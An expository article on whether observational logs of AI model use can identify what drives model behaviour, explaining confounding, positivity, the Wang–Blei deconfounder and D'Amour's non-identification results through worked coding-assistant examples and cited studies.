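# Can observational logs identify what drives an AI model's behaviour? Many-feature adjustment, hidden confounders and sensitivity analysis

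## What does it mean for a feature to drive a model's behaviour?

Causal attribution for AI models means finding out which properties of a model's inputs or training produce its outputs and failures. Much of the evidence comes from observational logs, which record the model's use without any random assignment. A log may hold dozens or hundreds of features per interaction, such as the prompt's length, the programming language, or the model the user picked. Analysts often regress an outcome on all of these features and interpret the coefficients as causal effects. But an unrecorded factor may influence both the features and the outcome, a problem long familiar in medicine and economics.

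In 2018 the statisticians Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed the deconfounder, a method that infers a substitute for the missing variable from the many features. To judge it or any rival method, we need to define precisely what an effect is and when a log contains enough information to determine one.

Informally, a feature drives a model's behaviour if changing the feature would change the behaviour. This is a stronger claim than saying the feature predicts the behaviour, because a feature sometimes predicts behaviour very well but has no effect on it.

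### A coding assistant's log

Suppose a company logs the sessions of its coding assistant. For each session, the log records many features of the prompt and one outcome, whether the session failed, but not the difficulty of the task. One of the features is whether the developer pasted in a stack trace, the printout a program leaves when it crashes. Developers do this more often when a bug is hard to fix.

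Of 1,000 sessions, 400 are hard and 600 are easy. The stack trace appears in 300 of the hard sessions and 100 of the easy ones. Half the hard sessions and a tenth of the easy ones fail, with or without a trace, so the trace has no effect by construction.

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stack trace | 150 of 300 failed (50%) | 10 of 100 failed (10%) | 160 of 400 failed (40%) |
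| Without one | 50 of 100 failed (50%) | 50 of 500 failed (10%) | 100 of 600 failed (17%) |

The company can see only the last column, where failure is more than twice as common with the trace. With 1,000 sessions, that difference is too large to be due to chance. But if the company told its developers to stop pasting traces, the failure rate would not change.

Something similar happened in research on coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. Earlier studies had reported that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked this on 9,374 runs by 19 agents, all working on the same 500 software tasks. Failed runs were longer for every agent, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared runs within the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs were longer,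 averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Hard tasks take more steps and also produce more failures, which was enough to reverse the direction of the overall comparison.

The within-task comparison can also mislead, because it compares different agents, and the better agents may be the ones that take more steps. It was possible only because nearly every agent had attempted every task, whereas most tasks appear only once in a log of ordinary use.

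### Setting a feature and seeing a feature

Task difficulty in these examples is a confounder, something that affects both the features and the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the standard notation for separating its effect from the effects of the features, and *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) applies it to many features. A is the list of features, Y is the outcome and U is the confounder. P(Y | a) is the distribution of the outcome among the sessions that happened to have the feature values a. P(Y | do(a)), the intervention distribution, is the distribution the outcome would have if somebody set the features to a in every session. The paper gives the example of a scientist who wants to know how fast cells would grow if an experimenter knocked out certain genes, but has data only on cells where the genes were already active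 or inactive.

If U is on record, two conditions are enough to get from seeing to setting. One is unconfoundedness: U accounts for every route by which a common cause could link the features to the outcome. The other is positivity, which requires that every feature combination of interest can occur at every value of U. The intervention distribution then follows from the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_u P(Y | a, u) P(u)

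The adjustment averages the failure rates at each level of difficulty, weighting each level by its share of all sessions. For the coding assistant, this gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26 with the trace, and the same 26% without it. The raw comparison uses the same failure rates but weights them by P(u | a) instead of P(u), which accounts for the entire spurious effect. Among sessions with a trace, 75% are hard, so the raw rate is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.40. Among sessions without one, only a sixth are hard, so the raw rate is 17%.

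Positivity is often more than a technicality. If nobody had ever pasted a stack trace for an easy task, there would be no sessions from which to estimate the failure rate for that combination, and the formula could not be computed. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that this requirement applies within every stratum of the confounder, which is much stronger than requiring each feature value to occur somewhere in the data. It also becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. Twenty yes-or-no features make over a million combinations, and each would have to be possible for both hard and easy tasks. The usual advice to adjust for everything available therefore involves a trade-off, because each added variable makes it more believable that no confounder is missing but less believable that every combination occurs in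 the data.

If difficulty is again missing from the log, neither P(Y | a, u) nor P(u) is available, so the formula is still true but we can't use it. Statisticians call an effect identified if the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the given kind allow only one value for it. The effect of the stack trace is not identified from this log, and a little arithmetic shows how wide a range of values remains possible.

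Suppose the trace really helps, cutting failures from 70% to 52% on hard tasks and from 6% to 4% on easy ones. With the same mix of tasks as before, there would be 156 + 4 = 160 failures in the 400 sessions with a trace and 70 + 30 = 100 in the 600 without, exactly the totals in the table. Yet 31.6% of sessions would fail if no prompt had a trace, and 23.2% if every prompt had one. Now suppose instead that difficulty plays no part and traces do harm, raising the failure rate from 17% to 40%. The totals are again the same. Ten million more sessions would let us estimate the 40% and the 17% to several decimal places, but all three explanations would still fit the data.

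Analysts can try to remove this confounding by recording task difficulty, but they can usually record only an indicator of it, and the indicators are poor. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 12 tasks that needed a change of no more than ten lines in a single file defeated all 19 agents. Human annotators had estimated that each would take under an hour, and four of them under 15 minutes. Every agent solved another 25 tasks that needed similarly small changes. The average change was 4.75 lines for the failed tasks and 3.76 for the solved ones, a difference well within chance. Mehtiyev and Assunção had to read the runs to find out what made the 12 tasks hard. In ten of them, it was judging where in the program's architecture the repair belonged. If a log recorded only the size of each change as its measure of difficulty, adjusting for that measure would leave most of the confounding in place.

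### Features that always occur together

A log can also fail to identify an effect when there is no hidden variable. Suppose the assistant has a "careful mode" switch that adds four things to the prompt: a style guide, a list of the project's files, a request to run the tests, and an instruction to ask before deleting anything. If 1 means present and 0 means absent, every session in the log is either 0000 or 1111. Suppose also that the tasks are equally hard in both groups, and that 30% of the 0000 sessions and 10% of the 1111 sessions fail.

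Careful mode as a whole cuts failures by 20 percentage points, but that figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the request to run the tests. The request might account for all 20 points, with the other three additions doing nothing. Each of the four additions might contribute five points. Or the test request might cut failures by 30 points while the file list, by distracting the model, raises them by ten. Each account reproduces both failure rates exactly, and there are no other rates to check them against.

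Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026) prove this for the same pair of combinations in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*. They study image generators asked for attribute combinations that are missing from the training images, but the argument applies to any outcome. The observed data determine the sum of the four contributions but give no information about how it divides among them. In the previous section's terms, positivity fails because the combination 0010 has probability zero.

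Statistical software will still return an answer, but its method determines how the association is divided among the four columns. Ordinary regression routines typically drop three of the columns and attribute the whole association to the one that remains, while ridge regression, a common variant that penalises large coefficients, divides it equally among all four.

Separating the effects of attributes requires observing them in different combinations. Demirel and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about how attributes combine, isolating the effect of every attribute value takes at least one combination plus one more for each additional value of each attribute. Four yes-or-no attributes therefore need at least five combinations, such as 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Comparing the other four with 0000 shows each attribute's effect only when the other three are absent. Finding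 out whether a request to run the tests still helps when the style guide is present would also require observing 1010.

### Three different effects

"What drives this model's behaviour?" can be a question about three different effects, and different things hide behind each of them.

The narrowest sense concerns the effect of input features on the model's output, which is unusually easy to identify. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) makes clear that the true properties of things in the world must be distinguished from the inputs a program receives. In the world, a nasty bug causes both the stack trace and the developer's long, exasperated prompt. The program receives only text and computes its output from that text, so the relations among features in the world don't affect what it does with a given input. If the whole input is recorded, nothing apart from the model's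 own randomness is left that could confound the effect, and an operator can even rerun the model on the stored input with one thing changed.

That argument depends heavily on the condition about the whole input. A recorded feature such as "contains a stack trace" is a summary, and prompts with traces differ from other prompts in many other ways. More seriously, logs omit much of what a deployed model receives, including instructions that the operator adds out of the user's sight, the assistant's memory of earlier sessions, and the contents of the files it opened. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, assembled 20,574 real coding sessions. For 9,114 of them (44%), the record did not show which agent the developer had been using, and the larger of the two data sources did not record the underlying model at all. When they used a language model to identify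 the agents' failures from the transcripts, one recurring error was attributing failures to the agent when that judgement depended on context missing from the log, such as project files or traces of the agent's tool use.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, assume that the user's unrecorded state does not affect the output once the context and the choice of model are fixed. They consider this natural for a stateless system that answers once, but say it generally fails over several rounds. In a conversation of five or ten turns, the developer's skill and patience shape each new message, and therefore the input to everything that follows.

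A study can instead estimate how features, or the choice of model, affect a later judgement or failure. The stack-trace example was about this kind of effect, and it is usually what a company wants to know. Here the person matters again, because people both shape the session and judge how it went. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model with a reputation for it, and rates the result generously. They also note that in coding, the difficulty of the repository and the developer's familiarity with it may influence both which assistant is chosen and whether its patch works.

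Real logs show this. In its Economic Index report on usage in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that users of its chat product chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, more often for higher-paid work. They used it for 34% of tasks typical of software developers and 12% of those typical of tutors. A raw comparison of success rates between models would therefore compare different kinds of work. The report also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. Comparing them with newer users within the same narrow task reduced the gap to about 3 points, and also controlling for model, country and type of use raised it to about 4. Practice may explain the remaining gap, but Anthropic notes that people who sign up early may differ from those who sign up later, and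 that those who got poor results may have left. Skill probably matters for the prompt features too. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, found that the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

The measured outcome can also depend on how closely developers checked the code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. When the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of the lines it produced survived into the developer's commits, compared with 55.9% when the person and agent shared the writing. The agent may have matched the developer's intent better in the first group, or the developer may have checked less, so Baumann and colleagues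 warn against a causal reading. Chat logs also omit what developers do elsewhere, such as discarding the code or fixing it by hand.

The third kind of effect is the effect of training choices on behaviour. König and colleagues define it as the difference between the expected outcome under a changed training recipe and under the original one, where the recipe covers everything the developers control, from the architecture and the data to the random seeds. Each observation is a whole trained model, so samples are small, and the most prominent confounder is release date. As architectures changed over the years, developers also increasingly tuned their training data towards the tasks in the benchmarks, so the fact that newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score doesn't show that newer architectures are better. Release dates are usually public, but the mix of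 training data is often undisclosed, even for models whose weights anyone can download, and developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret.

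## How does the deconfounder use many features to stand in for a hidden confounder?

If a log records only one feature, nobody can tell a hidden confounder from a real effect. Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, argued that a log with many features is different, because a hidden confounder that influences several features makes them correlated, and those correlations are visible in the log.

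*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* uses a running example in which each actor's effect on a film's revenue is estimated from only cast lists and revenues. In a talk with the same title, Blei (2022) explained the idea with the James Bond films. The characters M, Q and Miss Moneypenny appear only in Bond films, which always do well, so a regression of revenue on casts would attribute some of the series' earnings to the actors who play them. But those actors appear together so regularly that the cast list alone is enough to identify the Bond films.

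The same thing happens in the coding assistant's log. Suppose the log also records whether the developer mentions an earlier failed attempt, and that this happens in 80% of hard sessions and 20% of easy ones, whether or not there is a stack trace. Of the 400 sessions with a stack trace, 300 are hard and 100 are easy, so 260 of them also have the mention (240 hard and 20 easy). If the two features were unrelated, we would expect 176 sessions to have both, and the excess comes entirely from difficulty.

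### The algorithm

The deconfounder starts by fitting a factor model to the features, leaving the outcome out. A factor model gives each unit i (a session, a film or a person) a hidden value z_i, and assumes that the features are independent of one another among units with the same hidden value. In the simplest linear version, feature j of unit i is

a_ij = θ_j z_i + e_ij

where z_i and the noise e_ij have normal distributions with mean zero and variances λ² and σ². The number θ_j measures how strongly feature j depends on the hidden value.

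The analyst checks how well this model fits and tries another if the fit is poor. The next step is to compute the substitute confounder ẑ_i, the expected hidden value given the unit's features. In the linear model this is a weighted sum:

ẑ_i = Σ_j θ_j a_ij / (Σ_j θ_j² + σ²/λ²)

Last, the analyst fits an outcome model that treats the substitute as if it were a recorded variable:

y_i = β_0 + Σ_j β_j a_ij + γ ẑ_i + error

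The coefficient β_j is the estimated effect of raising feature j by one unit. More generally, for any outcome model f(a, z), the estimated average outcome with the features set to a is the average of f(a, ẑ_i) over all units. This is the adjustment formula with ẑ in place of U. Wang and Blei often adjust instead for "reconstructed causes", the feature values that the factor model predicts from ẑ_i.

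For the assistant's log, suppose there are twenty features besides the stack trace, each present in 80% of hard sessions and 20% of easy ones. Because these features are yes-or-no, we need a different factor model, which sorts sessions into two groups. With enough data, it would find that the features are common in one group, with about 40% of sessions, and rare in the other, with about 60%. It would not label the groups "hard" and "easy", but Wang and Blei don't require the hidden value to correspond to anything in the real world.

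The substitute confounder here is each session's probability of belonging to the first group. The odds start at 400 to 600. Each feature present multiplies them by four, and each feature absent divides them by four. A typical hard session has sixteen of the twenty features, which brings the odds to about 11 million to one. Within each group, sessions fail equally often with and without a trace, so the outcome model would estimate the trace's effect as near zero.

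In the fully linear version, ẑ_i is a weighted sum of features that are already in the regression, so we can raise γ, lower the β's to match, and get exactly the same predictions. As in the "careful mode" problem, the data fix a total but not how it divides. Imai and Jiang (2019) show in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that when the outcome model is additive and the factor model can be recovered from the data, the effects are identified if the expected hidden value is not linear in the features. In the log, that expected value is the probability of a hard session, which follows an S-shaped curve as the features accumulate. But the regression can separate that curve from the features' effects only if those effects are linear and additive.

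### What the predictive check tests

Wang and Blei say the method is appealing because it replaces an uncheckable search for confounders with the checkable goal of modelling the features well. To check a factor model, they hide a random selection of each unit's features, fit the model to the rest, and use it to simulate the hidden values. They then compare the log probabilities the model assigns to the real and simulated values. The predictive score is the share of simulations that are less probable under the model than the real data. A score near 0.5 is ideal, and one near zero means the real features are very unlike what the model would produce. They accept models that score above 0.1, a threshold they call subjective.

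A good score is meant to rule out a remaining confounder. If another hidden variable affected two of the features as well as the outcome, it would make those features correlated even among units with the same Z. This would contradict the assumption that the features are independent of one another given Z.

The argument works only for confounders that affect at least two of the recorded features. Suppose the developers of the company's oldest product have an editor plug-in that pastes stack traces automatically, and the assistant is bad at that product's code. Working on the old product then raises both the chance of a trace and the chance of failure, but doesn't affect the other twenty features. The trace is still independent of those features given difficulty, so the factor model would fit as well as before and pass its check, but the estimated effect of the trace would be wrong. The product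 is a single-cause confounder, and no score on the check could reveal it because the check doesn't use the outcome.

More features make single-cause confounders, which affect only one feature, less likely. Wang and Blei argue that a confounder is unlikely to affect only one of 100,000 positions in the genome. But they note that a confounder that influences several features becomes a single-cause confounder if the data include only one of them. An operator can therefore create this problem by trimming a log to the few columns that look interesting.

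### The assumptions, and their restatement

Wang and Blei assume that there are no unrecorded single-cause confounders, that one unit's features don't affect another unit's outcome, and that positivity holds. They also recommend the method only for features that do not cause one another, which excludes some pairs of features in a coding log. For example, pasting a stack trace makes a prompt longer, so traces and prompt length stay correlated however well the model captures difficulty. In some such cases, the only hidden value that makes two features independent is one of the features itself, and adjusting for it leaves no variation from which to estimate that feature's effect. Imai and Jiang consider this restriction an important limitation and give the example of a film in which casting Sean Connery as Bond may influence who plays M.

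Imai and Jiang also found a gap in the central assumption, "no unobserved single-cause confounders". The 2019 paper expressed it as a set of independence conditions, but they drew causal diagrams that satisfy the conditions and still contain such confounders. The problem arises because the distinction between single-cause and multi-cause confounders depends partly on how we describe the variables. Three separate confounders, each affecting one feature, can be bundled into one variable with three components that affects all three features, and a multi-cause confounder can be split up in the same way. Imai and Jiang conclude that telling the two kinds apart requires knowledge of the causal structure, including the part that involves unobserved variables. For the log, that means knowing about things like the plug-in.

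Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, restated the theory using a formulation that Imai and Jiang had suggested. It rests on what they call a multi-cause separator: a variable that makes the features independent of one another, contains no more information than that requires, and does not completely fix the value of any feature. There are two assumptions:

- **No unobserved single-cause confounders.** A multi-cause separator exists which, together with the recorded covariates, removes all confounding between the features and the outcome.
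- **Pinpointing.** A single function of the features determines every multi-cause separator exactly, so that Z = f(A).

From these assumptions they prove that any multi-cause separator removes the confounding. A separator that does so exists by assumption, and pinpointing implies that there is only one separator, so the analyst must have found it. This proof makes the logic much clearer, but it also shows how heavily the result depends on the first assumption, that some variable removes all the confounding. Data on the features cannot confirm that assumption.

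Pinpointing the confounder requires each combination of features to occur at only one confounder value, so positivity cannot hold for the full set of features. In the log, only about one in a hundred trillion easy sessions would show all twenty signs of difficulty. This lets us be so sure which sessions are hard, but it also means we can't use the log to estimate how easy tasks would go if every prompt had all twenty signs. A limited number of yes-or-no features can pinpoint the confounder only approximately. Wang and Blei rely on results showing that for some factor models, including the linear one, the uncertainty about the hidden value vanishes as the numbers of units and features both grow.

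Blei has since agreed with critics that the pinpointing assumption is hard to accept and said that unmeasured single-cause confounding is probably present in practice. He now describes the deconfounder as an exploratory method that removes some of the bias, to be used alongside adjustment for any confounders the researcher can measure.

### What the three theorems give up

Wang and Blei could not apply the adjustment formula directly, because positivity fails for the full set of features. The three identification theorems in their 2019 paper all assume pinpointing and no unrecorded single-cause confounders. Each theorem also restricts either the question or the form of the answer.

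Theorem 6 concerns the average effect of changing all the features at once, from one combination to another, and it requires two further conditions. First, the outcome must be separable, meaning that the contributions of the confounder and the features simply add. Second, the substitute confounder must be a step function of the features, constant within regions and jumping between them. Any change in the average outcome within a region must then come from the features, so the analyst can measure the slope of the outcome with respect to the features there. Because the outcome is separable, these slopes do not depend on the substitute's value, and the analyst can add them up across regions.

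Separability is a strong assumption for a coding assistant. It rules out one of the explanations that fitted the stack-trace table, in which traces cut failures by 18 points on hard tasks and by 2 on easy ones. For yes-or-no features, the step-function condition requires that some other pair of combinations differ in the same way and share the same substitute value. No other pair differs in the same way as having all twenty signs of difficulty and having none, so the theorem does not cover that comparison. Imai and Jiang thought these restrictions might significantly limit the method's practical use.

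Theorem 7 allows the confounder and the features to interact, but covers only some of the features at a time. The chosen features must satisfy positivity given the substitute, and the rest keep their natural values. This theorem suits the stack trace because the other twenty features are almost enough to tell whether a session is hard, and both hard and easy sessions sometimes have traces and sometimes don't. With films, it would cover the average effect of adding Meryl Streep and Sean Connery to the cast, but not the revenue of a completely specified cast.

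Theorem 8 needs neither separability nor positivity. It gives the expected outcome if units with one combination of features had a different one, provided both combinations lead to the same substitute value. In Wang and Blei's example, the substitute is assumed to capture genre. An analyst could then estimate what a Bond film would have earned with the cast of the Bourne films, which are also about spies, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*. In the log, the company could estimate the effect of swapping one sign of a hard task for another, but not what would happen to hard sessions if the signs were absent.

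None of the three identifies the full intervention distribution P(Y | do(a)) for an arbitrary combination, the quantity D'Amour's impossibility theorem addresses. Wang and Blei therefore see no contradiction between his result and theirs.

### Wang and Blei's own tests

In their 2019 paper, Wang and Blei tested the method on three datasets. The first combines real features with a simulated outcome, so the true effects are known. The features are marital status and cumulative exposure to smoking, taken from 9,708 people in a 1987 American survey of medical spending. The hidden confounder is the age at which a person last smoked. Wang and Blei generated medical expenses from a linear formula containing all three variables, then removed this age from the data. The table gives the error in the two estimated effects, in hundredths, for the versions of the method that adjust for reconstructed features.

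| Adjustment | Predictive score | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.19 | 0.28 | 24.48 |
| Linear factor model | 0.03 | 20.02 | 4.77 | 24.80 |
| Quadratic factor model | 0.12 | 11.55 | 5.95 | 17.51 |
| The hidden variable itself | – | 5.06 | 0.07 | 5.14 |

The check correctly rejected the linear model. The quadratic model passed and halved the squared bias, but total error fell by only 28% because estimating a substitute confounder adds variance. Wang and Blei acknowledge this trade-off. The study used only two features, so it provides little evidence about what happens when there are many.

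Factor models can pass the check even when no valid substitute exists. In a variation on the same study, Wang and Blei added a third feature that marital status partly causes, which rules out a valid substitute under their theory. Both factor models still passed, with scores of 0.28 and 0.20. Adjustment reduced the squared bias from 41.89 to between 25 and 30, but it increased the variance so much that the total error ranged from 41.80 to 46.96, compared with 41.90 without adjustment.

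The genome study is closer to the setting the method was designed for. Geneticists already adjust for hidden ancestry by extracting common factors from people's genes, and Wang and Blei present several of these procedures as special cases of the deconfounder. They simulated 100,000 genetic variants for between 1,000 and 5,000 people, in 11 configurations with 100 datasets each. A simulated trait depended on one per cent of the variants and on each person's membership of a hidden group. None of the factor models they fitted had generated the data.

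The adjustment helped much more in some configurations than in others. In one with a strong genetic signal, the root mean squared error of the estimated effects (again in hundredths) was 49.66 without adjustment and 40.27 when the regression included the hidden group. The best factor model, a layered model called a deep exponential family, reached 41.05, closing over 90% of the gap. When the simulated ancestry varied smoothly across space and people clustered near the corners of the map, the error was 47.47 without adjustment, 46.95 with the same model and 44.22 with the hidden group included, so the model closed only 16% of the gap. Its predictive score there was a borderline 0.10, which was some warning of the problem. Mixture models nearly always failed the predictive check, and in some configurations their estimates were worse than those made without adjustment.

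With a weak genetic signal, the differences were mostly tiny, such as 6.55 without adjustment, 6.54 with the true group included and 6.47 with the best factor model. Including the true group already deals with the hidden confounder, so the deconfounder's small extra gain must have come from something else. Wang and Blei also deleted variants at random. The method's advantage over the unadjusted regression shrank as fewer variants remained, as we would expect if deletion turns multi-cause confounders into single-cause ones.

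The true effects in the film study are unknown. The data cover 2,828 films and the 901 actors who appeared in at least five of them, and the outcome is the logarithm of revenue. Three of four factor models passed the check, scoring between 0.12 and 0.15. Wang and Blei reasoned that a causal model should keep predicting well when the kind of film changes, so they tested the models on films unlike most of the training data. For non-English films, the average predictive log-likelihood (higher is better) was −2.5 with no adjustment, −2.1 with adjustment for recorded covariates and −1.5 with the best deconfounder models. For uncommon genres, the figures were −2.1, −1.9 and −1.2. On an ordinary random sample, the deconfounder did slightly worse than the unadjusted model, at −1.2 against −1.1.

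These tests measure prediction on unusual films. Directors chose the actors for reasons that may also have affected revenue, so better prediction does not establish that the actors' estimated effects are right. The corrections do look sensible. The casts whose estimated contribution fell most included those of the *X-Men*, *Avengers* and *Ocean's* films. The data did not record whether a film belonged to a series, which plausibly affects both who appears in it and how much it earns. Critics have since re-analysed the same films and compared the deconfounder with ordinary regression.

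## Why can many features still leave the effects undetermined?

The deconfounder can separate a confounder's influence from the features' own effects only if the data are compatible with just one way of separating them. D'Amour showed in 2019 that, in general, many ways are possible, even with unlimited data. Several factor models may fit the features equally well but imply different effects. And when only one model fits, the log still doesn't determine how the outcome depends on the confounder among sessions with the same features.

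### A confounder of unknown strength

D'Amour's first example is a model in which every relation is linear and all the noise is normal:

A = αU + ε_A

Y = βᵀA + γU + ε_Y

Here α lists how strongly the confounder U affects each of the m features, β lists the features' effects on the outcome, and γ is the confounder's effect on the outcome. The analyst wants to estimate β. Since all the variables are normal with mean zero, even with unlimited data the analyst can learn only their variances and covariances. These don't determine β, even though with many features they far outnumber the unknown parameters.

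Suppose a log has 100 features, all with the same effect b on the outcome. The hidden confounder U has variance 1 and effect γ on the outcome. Each feature is 0.1U plus independent noise of variance 1, so its variance is 1.01 and its covariance with each of the other 99 features is 0.01. These add up to 2, so the covariance between any one feature and the outcome is 2b + 0.1γ. In the log, this covariance is 0.3 and the outcome has variance 12.5. Every row below matches both numbers exactly.

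| Confounder's effect on the outcome (γ) | Effect of each feature (b) | Variance of the outcome's noise |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 |

A naive regression gives 0.15, the answer for γ = 0. The only limit on γ is that the noise variance can't be negative, which keeps γ between −4 and 4. Each feature's effect could therefore be anything from −0.05 to 0.35.

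D'Amour describes the same freedom as a matter of scale. If we multiply α by a number c and divide the standard deviation of U by c, the covariances among the features don't change. But with γ held fixed, the confounder now contributes less to the outcome (if c is above 1), and the features' effects have to make up the difference:

β₁(c) = β + Σ_AA⁻¹ α γ σ_U² (1 − 1/c)

where Σ_AA is the covariance matrix of the features and σ_U² the variance of U. Declaring that U has variance 1 doesn't help, because γ is then free instead, as in the table. D'Amour calls the set of parameter values that fit equally well the ignorance region. In his own numerical illustration, it included effects with the wrong sign and effects nearly twice the true size.

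Adding features does not necessarily shrink this region. D'Amour considers a sequence of problems in which the number of features, m, grows while each feature's effect and its dependence on U shrink in proportion to 1/√m, because otherwise the variance of the outcome would keep growing. If the true effect in the example is 0.10 with 100 features, it is 0.01 with 10,000, and the range becomes −0.005 to 0.035, which is as wide as before relative to the true effect.

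The result depends on that scaling, and D'Amour notes that it isn't the only reasonable one. Under this scaling, the features in the example together explain half the variance of U, however many there are. If all 10,000 features depended on U as strongly as the first 100 did, U could be estimated from them almost exactly. If the variance of the outcome given the features stayed at 8, the range for each effect would then be about 0.06 wide instead of 0.4. So the number of features matters less than how much they jointly reveal about the confounder.

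Even here, the data determine the difference between any two features' effects, because raising γ lowers every feature's effect by the same amount. Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general strategy in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*. When the effects of moving the features along the confounder's direction are not identified, they estimate only the effects of changes at right angles to it.

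### When only one factor model fits

Would a unique factor model solve the problem? If the features and the confounder are all yes-or-no variables, three features that depend on the confounder are enough to determine the factor model, except for which group is which. An analyst could then use the coding assistant's log to estimate what share of tasks are hard, and how likely a session with given features is to involve a hard task.

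D'Amour's second example shows that this is not enough. Let U = 1 mean that a task is hard and Y = 1 that the session fails, and suppose that 30% of all tasks are hard. Take one combination of features, a. Of the sessions that have it, 40% fail and half are hard. Write h for the failure rate of the hard sessions with this combination and e for that of the easy ones. The log supplies one equation:

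0.5h + 0.5e = 0.4

The adjustment formula combines the same two rates with different weights, those of the whole population of tasks:

P(Y=1 | do(a)) = 0.3h + 0.7e

If all the failures happened in hard sessions, then h = 0.8 and e = 0, and the answer is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If they all happened in easy sessions, then h = 0 and e = 0.8, and the answer is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Every value in between is also possible.

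Features that reveal more about the task can widen the range of possible answers. Suppose instead that 98% of the sessions with combination a are hard, so that 0.98h + 0.02e = 0.4. Easy sessions are now so rare that their failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1 without much effect on the total. At e = 0, h is 0.408 and the answer is 0.3 × 0.408 = 0.12. At e = 1, h is 0.388 and the answer is 0.3 × 0.388 + 0.7 = 0.82. The range from 0.12 to 0.82 is more than twice as wide as before.

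| Share of sessions with these features that are hard | Possible failure rate, hard (h) | Possible failure rate, easy (e) | Possible P(Y=1 \| do(a)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 to 1 | 0.39 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| 30% | 0 to 1 | 0.14 to 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.24 to 0.56 |
| 98% | 0.39 to 0.41 | 0 to 1 | 0.12 to 0.82 |

In the last row we know the failure rate of hard sessions almost exactly. But 70% of tasks are easy, so the formula gives 70% of its weight to easy sessions with these features, and there are hardly any, which is a near-violation of positivity. The width of the range approaches 0.7, the share of easy tasks, as the features come closer to showing that a task is hard, and 0.3 as they come closer to showing that it is easy. Only the combination that carries no information about difficulty gives an exact answer, because its mix of hard and easy tasks matches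 the population's. With more features, more sessions resemble the first and last rows, and in the limit nearly all of them do.

What the log lacks in each row is the dependence between the outcome and the confounder among sessions with the same features. Statisticians describe it with a copula, a function that links two variables whose separate distributions are already known:

P(Y, U | a) = P(Y | a) P(U | a) c(Y, U | a)

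D'Amour's *Comment* (2019) on the deconfounder paper uses this to divide the joint distribution of features, outcome and confounder into three factors. Good fit to the observed data constrains the first, the distribution of features and outcomes. The assumption of no unobserved single-cause confounders constrains the second, the factor model. Nothing constrains the third, the copula. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) expresses both gaps as integral equations without unique solutions, and 0.5h + 0.5e = 0.4 is a simple version of such an equation. Changing the copula has no effect on the observed data, so *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Zheng, D'Amour and Franks, 2021) varies it to see which effects remain possible.

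### The theorem and its proof

D'Amour's Theorem 1 generalises the example. It assumes that a hidden variable U accounts for all the confounding, that the features are independent of one another given U, and that the outcome model P(Y | u, a) can take any form. Under these assumptions, even an analyst who knows the joint distribution of U and the features cannot identify the intervention distribution P(Y | do(a)) unless it equals P(Y | a) for almost every a.

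The proof has two cases. Suppose first that the features leave some uncertainty about U. In terms of the copula, the adjustment formula is

P(Y | do(a)) = P(Y | a) Σ_u c(Y, u | a) P(u)

The data determine everything on the right except the copula c. The copula c = 1 always fits the data, and it means the outcome and the confounder are unrelated among sessions with the same features. The sum is then 1, so the intervention distribution equals P(Y | a). The true copula also fits the data, so if the true intervention distribution differs from P(Y | a), at least two answers are possible.

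Now suppose that the features determine U exactly, so that U = f(A). This removes the ambiguity about the copula, but each combination a occurs with only one value of the confounder. If U takes more than one value, the adjustment formula requires P(Y | a, u) for some u other than f(a). No session has that pairing, and the outcome model can take any form, so that probability could take any value. If U takes only one value, it isn't a confounder, and P(Y | do(a)) equals P(Y | a), which completes the proof.

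The exception for unconfounded data is of little use to an analyst, who can't tell from the log whether it applies. In the 50% row above, the data are consistent with both the unconfounded answer of 0.40 and an answer of 0.24.

The second case matters most for the deconfounder, which depends on pinpointing U. D'Amour shows that positivity must fail whenever the analyst can recover U more and more accurately as features are added. Suppose a rule classifies a logged session as hard if it shows more than half the signs of difficulty. The rule misclassifies about one in 10 easy sessions with three signs, and about one in 1,800 with twenty. The adjustment needs data from the misclassified sessions, which become rarer as the rule becomes more accurate.

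Imai and Jiang noticed a further problem that arises even with few features. Wang and Blei's positivity condition concerns the true confounder, but the algorithm adjusts for a substitute computed from the features. Sessions with identical features therefore always have identical substitutes, even if the true confounder varies among them, so nobody can compare the same features at two values of the substitute. Flexible factor models can make this worse. Raykov and colleagues warn that such models may fit the features well while producing a substitute that nearly reproduces them, and they use priors that favour a coarser substitute.

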